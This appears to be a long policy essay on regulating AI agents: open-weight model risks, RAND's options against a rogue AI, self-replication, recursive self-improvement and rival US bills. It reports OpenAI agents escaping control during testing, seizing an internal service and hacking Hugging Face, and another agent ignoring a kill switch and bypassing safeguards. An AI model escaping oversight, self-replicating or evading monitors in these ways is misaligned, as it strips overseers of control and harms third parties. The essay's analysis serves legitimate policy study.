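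This is a strong argument for fixed limits, but the theorem doesn't show that monitoring is useless in practice. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many purposes. He also concedes that a gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. The gate must also be secure, unlike the internal service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

The Digital Fairness Act, an EU law the Commission proposed on 11 November, would let consumers set limits of this kind. People who use an agent to make purchases would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a maximum price), or none. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes that they would still have to confirm any contract for which the agent's provider receives a payment or has another conflict of interest. A price limit is easier to apply than a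 general instruction to supervise, though the Claude Code figures suggest that many people will choose fewer confirmations over time.

Finally, a company can slow its agents down or run fewer of them. With 150 reviewers at work and 30 seconds per review, the 30,000 agents could each take one consequential action every 100 minutes. Many of them would not be worth running at that pace, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that close oversight undermines the reason for having agents at all. A company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors, so it would need a rule that bound them too. Article 14 may already contain such a rule, because it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's autonomy. A regulator could read this to mean that nobody may run more high-risk agents than their overseers can follow. The technical standards for the high-risk rules could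 include this limit explicitly before the duty begins to apply in December 2027.

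## Open-weight models and copies beyond a developer's reach

The measures discussed so far, including a limit on how many agents a company may run, depend on a company controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody has that control, because people can change and run their own copies without the developer's knowledge.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models. It is also the open model that Hugging Face's investigators used in July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, as having unrestricted open weights. It lists some others, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as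 restricted because their licences attach conditions, though a developer can enforce these only against users it can find.

### What a regulator loses

The European Commission can ask a developer to recall a dangerous model. A recall can work for a closed model because the developer and its partners hold all the copies. Z.ai could remove its open-weight model GLM-5.2 from its own website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. An order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would fail for the same reason.

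A regulator also loses the central record of what the model does. In July, OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers because it could search its own systems. Someone who runs agents on a downloaded model has any logs on their own computer, and can delete them or turn logging off.

Most safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that developers cannot apply filters, monitoring or bans to every user once the weights are public. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests of recent open models, refusals were rare and hardly hindered the work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of a newer Moonshot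 model, which helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

Developers can still test a model's safety before release, but the results apply to the model as published, and users can retrain it to behave differently. A regulator could require developers to test a version with the safeguards removed. That would better show what users could do with the model at release, but not what they could do a year later with better tools.

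The law can still bind the people who use the model. California's AB 316 stops anyone who modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy. But the authorities face thousands of users instead of one large company, and many are unknown and most could not pay for a serious accident. The EU's AI Act requires a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. The Commission would then have someone to contact and perhaps to fine, but the representative could not retrieve the copies either.

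### Four to seven months

Closed models have so far reached each new level of ability first, and open models have followed. The lag is the time a regulator has to act after a dangerous capability first appears in public.

Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, a gap of 8 points, or about as much as separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. AISI looked only at hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack, found the closed model that each open model matched, and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven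 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, adds an earlier and a later estimate:

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

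These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, so by its measurements open models were catching up, but Epoch's later figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's new range. The true gap may also be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, whose copies of the open models may perform worse.

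OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in early September 2026. If AISI's lag held, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. It may take longer, because AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models have made since April. Legislation takes much longer than either estimate. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it, and the EU postponed its rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, more than twice the longest lag in the table.

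Regulators also lose some of the time before they learn that the capability exists. AISI's highest figure for Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks appeared 25 days after the model's release, about a fifth of a four-month lag. A developer knows earlier, while the model is still internal, so requiring it to report dangerous capabilities then would give regulators more time with little added burden.

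AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Lack of money is unlikely to stop attackers. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A model months behind the best can therefore still be dangerous to anyone who is slow to update.

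### Copies that nobody authorised

Even if a developer doesn't publish a model's weights, the model might spread because someone steals it or because it copies itself. A stolen closed model is as hard to recall as an open one, though the thief may not share it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers evaluations of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without human help. The best models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and AISI cautioned that models were still unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected.

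A model is less likely to succeed when it has to complete more steps. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes five steps only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). This understates the model's chances if it can try again after a failure, but each new attempt also gives somebody another chance to notice.

Whether copies would keep spreading depends, as with an infectious disease, on how many lasting new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. Starting from 100 copies, the tenth generation would have about 11 if each copy makes 0.8 new ones on average, but about 619 if each makes 1.2. The authorities could therefore stop the growth without finding every copy, provided they found copies quickly enough, or made new computers hard enough to obtain, to bring the average below one. With an open-weight model, however, even removing every copy might not end the problem for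 good, because anyone could restart the spread from the published weights.

AISI's caution is also a year old. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded against AISI's hardened test network, which suggests that the best models are now much better at long sequences of steps, although the network had no human defenders. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities an AI agent would need to escape and acquire its own resources, but that the gap was narrowing rapidly.

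### Agents that can change models

An agent can keep running after it loses its model, even if no one copies the weights. It consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, one of the two law professors who argued against a kill switch in the Washington Examiner, told USA Today that the model is like an actor in a play, which can go on with an understudy if the actor drops out. A harness that loses its connection to OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, then to other American companies, and finally to a Chinese model.

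According to Nguyen, a basic harness needs only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, often on several computers at once, so the only sure way to stop it is to shut down the internet. He is right that an order to a single developer may achieve little. But his conclusion is too strong for agents that rely on the most capable models, because those models need large data centres. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the reasoning of such agents passes through a small number of cloud providers worldwide, and regard traffic to those providers as the most reliable place to detect an agent outside human control. Providers could stop a harness that moves between them by sharing warnings and refusing the same accounts.

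A law could therefore place a duty on cloud providers when the developer can no longer help. They also host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware. The law could require them to know their customers, keep records and cut off an agent on request. It would not affect people who run a model on their own machines. Bollinger and colleagues note that outsiders can see much less there. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that can run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. A duty on cloud providers would give a regulator longer than the four to seven months, but only until the capability reached home computers.

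### RAND's three last resorts

If an AI system spread worldwide despite all this, a government would have few good options. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for the research organisation RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that the system was already spreading around the world and was likely to cause a catastrophe soon. He chose options that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

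The most drastic option for stopping an AI system that resists human control is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics it runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Data centres might survive, since a metal-clad building without windows weakens the field tenfold. The pulse could also wreck the power grid that people need, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Nobody can find out how well the method works without using it, and Vermeer thinks it may not be viable.

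A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. It would also disrupt payments, emergency services, industrial controls and much else. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Governments could order the large network companies to stop directing traffic. They would need nearly all of these companies to comply, and most are probably outside the United States.
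- They could shut down the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organisations run these servers, and nine are based in America, so this is more practical. But saved copies of the addresses would keep much of the internet working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numbers directly.
- They could disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 such buildings, so this would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

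Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work offline.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the system with other AI. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the system's copies and delete them. These tools would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, and the hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while its opponent had to steal computing power. But tight human control might leave the hunter too limited to win, and without that control it might become a second rogue system. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they don't yet exist.

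Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important, and that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis. His study is a preliminary analysis by one author, and it deliberately leaves out local measures. Cutting the power to a data centre does far less harm than any of the global options, and Vermeer told USA Today that switching off a single building could be "trivially easy". But owners have an incentive not to do so, because a shutdown angers every customer in the building. He doubts that operators would use a switch unless the law made them liable for failing to.

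The authorities would also have to know whose system it was. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it. Hugging Face faced the same problem in July on a much smaller scale. Gruetzemacher (2026), who had reviewed Vermeer's paper, observes that very little research addresses what to do once a system is outside human control. He proposes a plan for containing such a system and making infrastructure more resilient to it.

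### The case for publishing weights

To prevent an open-weight emergency, developers would sometimes have to keep weights private, which has drawbacks, including a greater concentration of power. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 overnight in June, but a company running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. AISI counts this independence among the benefits of open models, along with privacy, because users don't have to send their data to the developer, and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task. The same independence prevents a regulator from stopping a dangerous copy, so removing the risk means giving up some of the benefit.

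Open weights also help independent researchers. Anyone who has a model's weights can test it and publish the results without asking the developer, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers need the weights or something close to them. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders is more disputed. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 in July because closed models had blocked its investigators. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can help prevent millions more. The safety researcher Papadatos replies that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face is an expert technology company,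 so its success is weak evidence about hospitals. Developers could also give vetted defenders access to closed models with fewer filters, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, provided that a victim can get that access within hours.

These benefits are a good reason not to restrict most open models. They are less persuasive for a model that could do irreversible harm on a large scale, because a mistaken release could not be undone. A legislature could require developers to delay publishing models above a set capability threshold until defenders have had time to prepare. The public would still get most of the benefits later. The United States has no such rule. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of certain closed models reportedly does not cover open ones.

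### What the United States and China could agree

An American threshold would not bind Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, and strict American rules could push customers towards them. Derek Bambauer, Nguyen's co-author, thinks the Kill Switch Act could likewise make foreign models more attractive. The Chinese government could bind these three companies, so an agreement with China could subject them to limits that American law cannot impose.

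Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue that would meet by November. China described it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They are also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives the same account in outline.

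After Presidents Trump and Xi met in China later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The warning channel could help after an accident. If agents running on a Chinese open model attacked American hospitals, Washington could ask Beijing what it knew, and each government could assure the other that it was not behind the attack. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but copies of the model would remain in circulation. The exchange on testing could matter more, because it concerns the period before release, when a developer can still keep the weights private. So far, Bessent has described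 an exchange of practices, not a limit on what companies may publish.

Such a limit would be easier to verify than most promises about AI, because anyone can see that a company has released a model for download, while checking what a laboratory is training requires access to its data centres. Leaks and thefts would still cause disputes, because a government could claim that a release was an accident. The agreement would also have to include other countries as their laboratories caught up. If the best laboratory outside the agreement were a year behind, the agreement might delay an open release by about a year, which is longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

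## The SAFE AI Act and rival bills in the US Congress

An agreement with China about open releases would require each government to be able to hold back its own companies' models, and the United States has no statute written for that purpose. In November and December 2026, members of Congress published several proposals that would create one. The proposals would mostly require someone to check an AI system, and the company's control over it, before the company puts the system to use, whereas the laws California is using against OpenAI penalise a company for something that has already happened.

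The most far-reaching proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so the details may still change.

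### Government evaluators inside AI companies

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The coverage of internal use matters because most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, before what most people would call deployment. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so the law would also need rules on where and how anyone may run an untested model.

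Other industries have resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s and moves them regularly so they do not grow too close to the staff. An inspector who sees a problem must also be able to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank act on them.

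An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have seen the alert of 27 June and the takeover of the internal service on 5 July. The evaluator might have misread them, as OpenAI's staff did, but would have had no test schedule to keep and could have asked for a halt before the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI might not have had to comply, because Jacobs describes the emergency power as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and agents using an unplanned message board might not have seemed to pose one.

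The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. California's AB 316 only stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, and the plaintiff must still prove negligence. If the federal rule requires no proof of fault, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

Liability and evaluators would work better together. In the earlier example of a firm that omits a $50 million safeguard, an evaluator with access to the firm's records might raise the chance of detection above 2.5%, the point at which the firm is better off installing the safeguard.

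### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to develop more capable AI systems, which then help develop the next ones. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal for federal rules, reported early signs of it in existing systems. People still take part in this work, but they could eventually leave most of it to the models.

Whether the process accelerates depends on how much each generation speeds up research and on how much harder the next one is to build. Suppose that the first generation takes 12 months and that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If building each generation takes *d* times as much work as building the one before, then generation *n* takes

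*12 × (d / 1.5)^(n − 1)* months

| Generation | Same work each time (*d* = 1) | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 12 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 12 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12 | 37.9 |

Depending on the assumptions, progress explodes, continues steadily or slows down, and nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The explosion in the first column also cannot last long if part of the work cannot be sped up. If four of the original 12 months go on experiments that research cannot shorten, every generation will take at least four months.

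The scenario in the first column would be a serious problem for human control. A regulator that needs three months to test a model could finish comfortably before the second generation but not before the fifth. The models would also do work that affects whether people can control later models, such as choosing training data and writing monitoring software. A model that evades monitoring could pass that behavior on, deliberately or through a flaw nobody noticed. All this would happen inside the company, where rules that begin at a model's release do not apply.

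The office of Rep. George Whitesides cites a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the government track how far AI systems are improving themselves.

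The SAFE AI Act would go beyond tracking, and Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle the problem directly. Under the bill, CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could require companies to keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

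Like a licence threshold, a limit on capabilities would be hard to apply because a model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count. But a company allowed only to double its computing power in a year would still get the effect of a sixfold increase if better methods made each unit three times as productive. CAISI would probably have to limit both capabilities and inputs.

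The oversight requirement may be more practical in AI development than in ordinary use of AI agents. A person who must approve thousands of small actions soon stops reading them, but AI development also involves a few large decisions, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to the systems that train its successor. A company could put a named researcher in charge of each large decision and allow a week to make it.

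Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on 30 November that includes a simpler limit. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the first column of the table, a 90-day wait adds a quarter to the first generation's 12 months but more than doubles the fifth's 2.4 months. The wait would therefore have little effect if progress stayed slow and the most effect if it accelerated, and regulators would not have to measure capability.

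### The 18-month delay

The Secretary of Commerce would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after signing. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, so a capability that appeared on the day of signing could be freely available about a year before the Act's main protections began. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

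CAISI would need time to write standards and recruit people who can test frontier models, whom AI companies pay very well. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because the standards were late. But some of the Act's duties need less preparation. Companies already report some incidents to California, so a federal reporting duty could start within weeks. A company could also describe its use of AI in AI research long before CAISI had decided how much of that use to allow.

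The Act also has to pass, and any bill that Congress has not enacted by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. President Trump, who could veto the Act, has opposed anything that might hinder the industry. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, in the House.

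### Four rival proposals

The week the SAFE AI Act's text appeared, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The FRONTIER Act is older and grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill was introduced on 23 July, only seven weeks after that draft. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's agreement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

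Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report of 16 October, the draft would let the government block a model only because of a foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. They announced their bill in early September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

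| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | On what finding | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No finding of danger needed, because release requires approval | Stronger state laws remain |
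| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Danger, but with no binding federal safety standards | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Overrides some state laws |
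| Sanders–Casar ban | No advance testing reported | The ban itself forbids development | That the system is superintelligent | Not reported |

When the evidence about a model is unclear, a licensing law and a blocking law produce opposite results. For example, METR could not reliably measure Sol's time horizon. Under the MONITOR Act, Sol would have stayed off the market until a regulator was satisfied, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could have gone on sale unless the government proved an imminent risk to a judge. But a licence needed only for release would not have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's draft mentions internal use, and a judge could apparently suspend it.

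The word "imminent" may be the greatest weakness in Anthropic's draft. Suppose tests suggest a 1% chance that a model will cause $500 billion in damage within two years. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably say that an event with a 1% chance of happening isn't imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused deaths or damage on the scale the draft requires. The draft concerns risk, so past harm isn't necessary, but without it the government would have less evidence to show the judge.

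The draft's process is also slow for an emergency. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which must then persuade the judge. OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face in about two and a half days, less time than the evaluator has to report.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. In June, for example, the government ordered Claude Fable 5 cut off without asking a judge or alleging a risk of $1 billion in damage. The draft would let only the Commerce Department act, and only through the court. Anthropic thought the June order was a mistake, so it has an obvious interest in this change, but court approval is a normal protection for anyone the government orders to stop doing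 business. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

Letting companies pay their evaluators creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the result, which is sensible but not sufficient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities. The agencies wanted repeat business, and a bank that expected a low grade from one agency could go to another. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators to companies.

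Supporters of private verifiers reply that government is too slow to evaluate AI systems itself. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology and calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results. Competition would help if companies wanted a strict verifier, and they would be more likely to want one if a lenient evaluation increased their liability after an accident.

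### State laws as a floor

The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the version in Trahan's November summary would keep the more protective state laws and override only the weaker ones. Jacobs likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling".

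State law is currently the main source of binding American rules on frontier models, although companies complain, with reason, that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework then proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. If Congress replaced California's reporting duties with federal ones that begin after 18 months, neither might apply for a long period. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It might still leave California's case against OpenAI intact, because that case relies on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

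The White House has opposed state AI rules even when Republicans proposed them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

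### The White House accord

The administration has relied instead on a voluntary accord, which AP reports Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It mainly calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. The White House's SI Force, a body for superintelligence policy, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors.

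That is far quicker than the SAFE AI Act could be. If companies keep releasing models at their recent pace, auditors who start in January could examine two or three generations of models before government evaluators start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

But the accord imposes no legal duty. A company that misses the deadline, or hires an auditor and ignores the findings, breaks no law. In the deterrence formula, *F* is limited to embarrassment and White House displeasure. That displeasure may matter to a company that remembers the order against Fable 5, but it depends on what the president wants at the time, and he has said he wants the industry to move fast. The accord would be more useful if the companies published the auditors' findings, because Congress could then base the statutory standards on actual cases.

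### The case for acting in advance

Whether to hold a model back can be put as a comparison of costs. Holding it back is worthwhile if

*r × p × H × (1 − s) > D*

Here *p* is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe if the company uses it now, *H* is the size of the catastrophe, *s* is the chance that people regain control before most of the harm occurs, *r* is the share of the risk that the delay removes, and *D* is the loss the delay causes.

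Suppose that *p* is 1%, *H* is $10 trillion and a year's delay costs $50 billion. If people would regain control nine times in ten, even a delay that removed all the risk would save only $10 billion, and the company should go ahead. If they would regain it only one time in five, such a delay would save $80 billion, so waiting would be worthwhile if it removed more than 62.5% of the risk. These numbers are invented, and money is a poor measure of a catastrophe that kills people, but the example shows how much the decision to wait can depend on how likely people are to regain control.

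Liability cannot replace the delay in such a case, because no company could pay for all the harm, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. A 1% risk of $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $100 billion for everyone together, before any compensation. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would therefore take far too much risk even if it were certain to be held liable.

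Fair evidence suggests that control is easier to keep than to regain. OpenAI could switch off its agents once it knew what they were doing, because they ran on its own computers. Tom's Hardware mentions another OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several safeguards, but people could still stop it manually. RAND's study found no existing tool that was likely to be reliable against a system that had spread around the world. In July, keeping control would have meant leaving the hacking tests switched off for longer, which would have taken OpenAI some time and made an evaluation late.

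This argument supports early action only for systems that could do irreversible harm on a large scale. For a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, *s* is close to 1 and *H* is small, so ordinary liability is enough.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI that much of this argument depends on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. A laboratory may improve a model quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and one that was hard to control would lose customers.

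They also distinguish capability from power. A system that can plan an attack does no damage unless it has access to something it can damage. People can restrict that access, audit the system and install fail-safes without solving alignment. They therefore favor resilience (making society better able to withstand and recover from failures) over limits on who may develop AI. In the formula, they think *p* is low and *s* is high, but they distrust any number for *p* because there is no record of similar catastrophes to base it on.

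The breach of July 2026 partly supports them. Hugging Face noticed the intruder within days, fixed the vulnerabilities and recovered, showing the kind of resilience they recommend. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the research model's agents reached it directly from the laboratory, when nobody had adopted the model or trusted it with anything important. Recursive self-improvement can also begin without outside adoption, since the first organisation to adopt a new model for AI research is normally the one that built it.

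Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to invented probabilities is fair, and it applies to the 1% above. It is a good reason to collect evidence before imposing drastic limits, and much of the SAFE AI Act would help collect that evidence. They favour incident reporting and other policies that reduce uncertainty, so the disagreement is mainly about the power to block a model and the limits on growth. A legislature that found both sides plausible could start the evaluations and reports at once, and require stronger evidence to block a model than to order an inspection.

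### Hanson on the costs of a pause

The economist Robin Hanson has criticised proposals to pause AI since 2023, when he argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* that a moratorium would be misguided. He doubts that an AI system will rapidly improve itself and turn on its makers, because several unlikely things would have to happen together, including a sudden leap in ability, a radical change in the system's goals, and owners failing to notice either until it is too late.

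*Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* (2022) argues that early work on the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist yet is mostly wasted, because people know little about them. A later society will be richer and will have real systems to study. On this view, *r* is small, because a year spent waiting removes little risk if nobody knows what to fix.

Delay also does harm if AI turns out as well as its developers hope. If AI-designed medicines would eventually save a million lives a year, introducing them a year later would mean a million more deaths. A pause might last longer than its supporters intend. The regulator has a reason to keep waiting, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed, but few people will ever know which cures it delayed.

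These are serious objections to a general halt, such as the one the advocacy group Irreplaceable demands. AP quotes its director, Phil Aroneanu, as saying that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, but he does not say how long Congress would need. The objections are weaker against a wait of 60 to 90 days, or against a block on one model while its maker fixes a known fault. A delay is more likely to remove risk if it is used for a specific task. In November, for example, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

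Events have also weakened Hanson's case. He argued for waiting on the assumption that the dangerous systems were still hypothetical, but researchers can now study agents that evaded their developer's controls. The assumption that owners would fail to notice no longer looks unlikely either, since OpenAI overlooked or misread the warnings for most of two months. These events aren't evidence of a sudden leap in ability, which remains the most doubtful part of the scenario.

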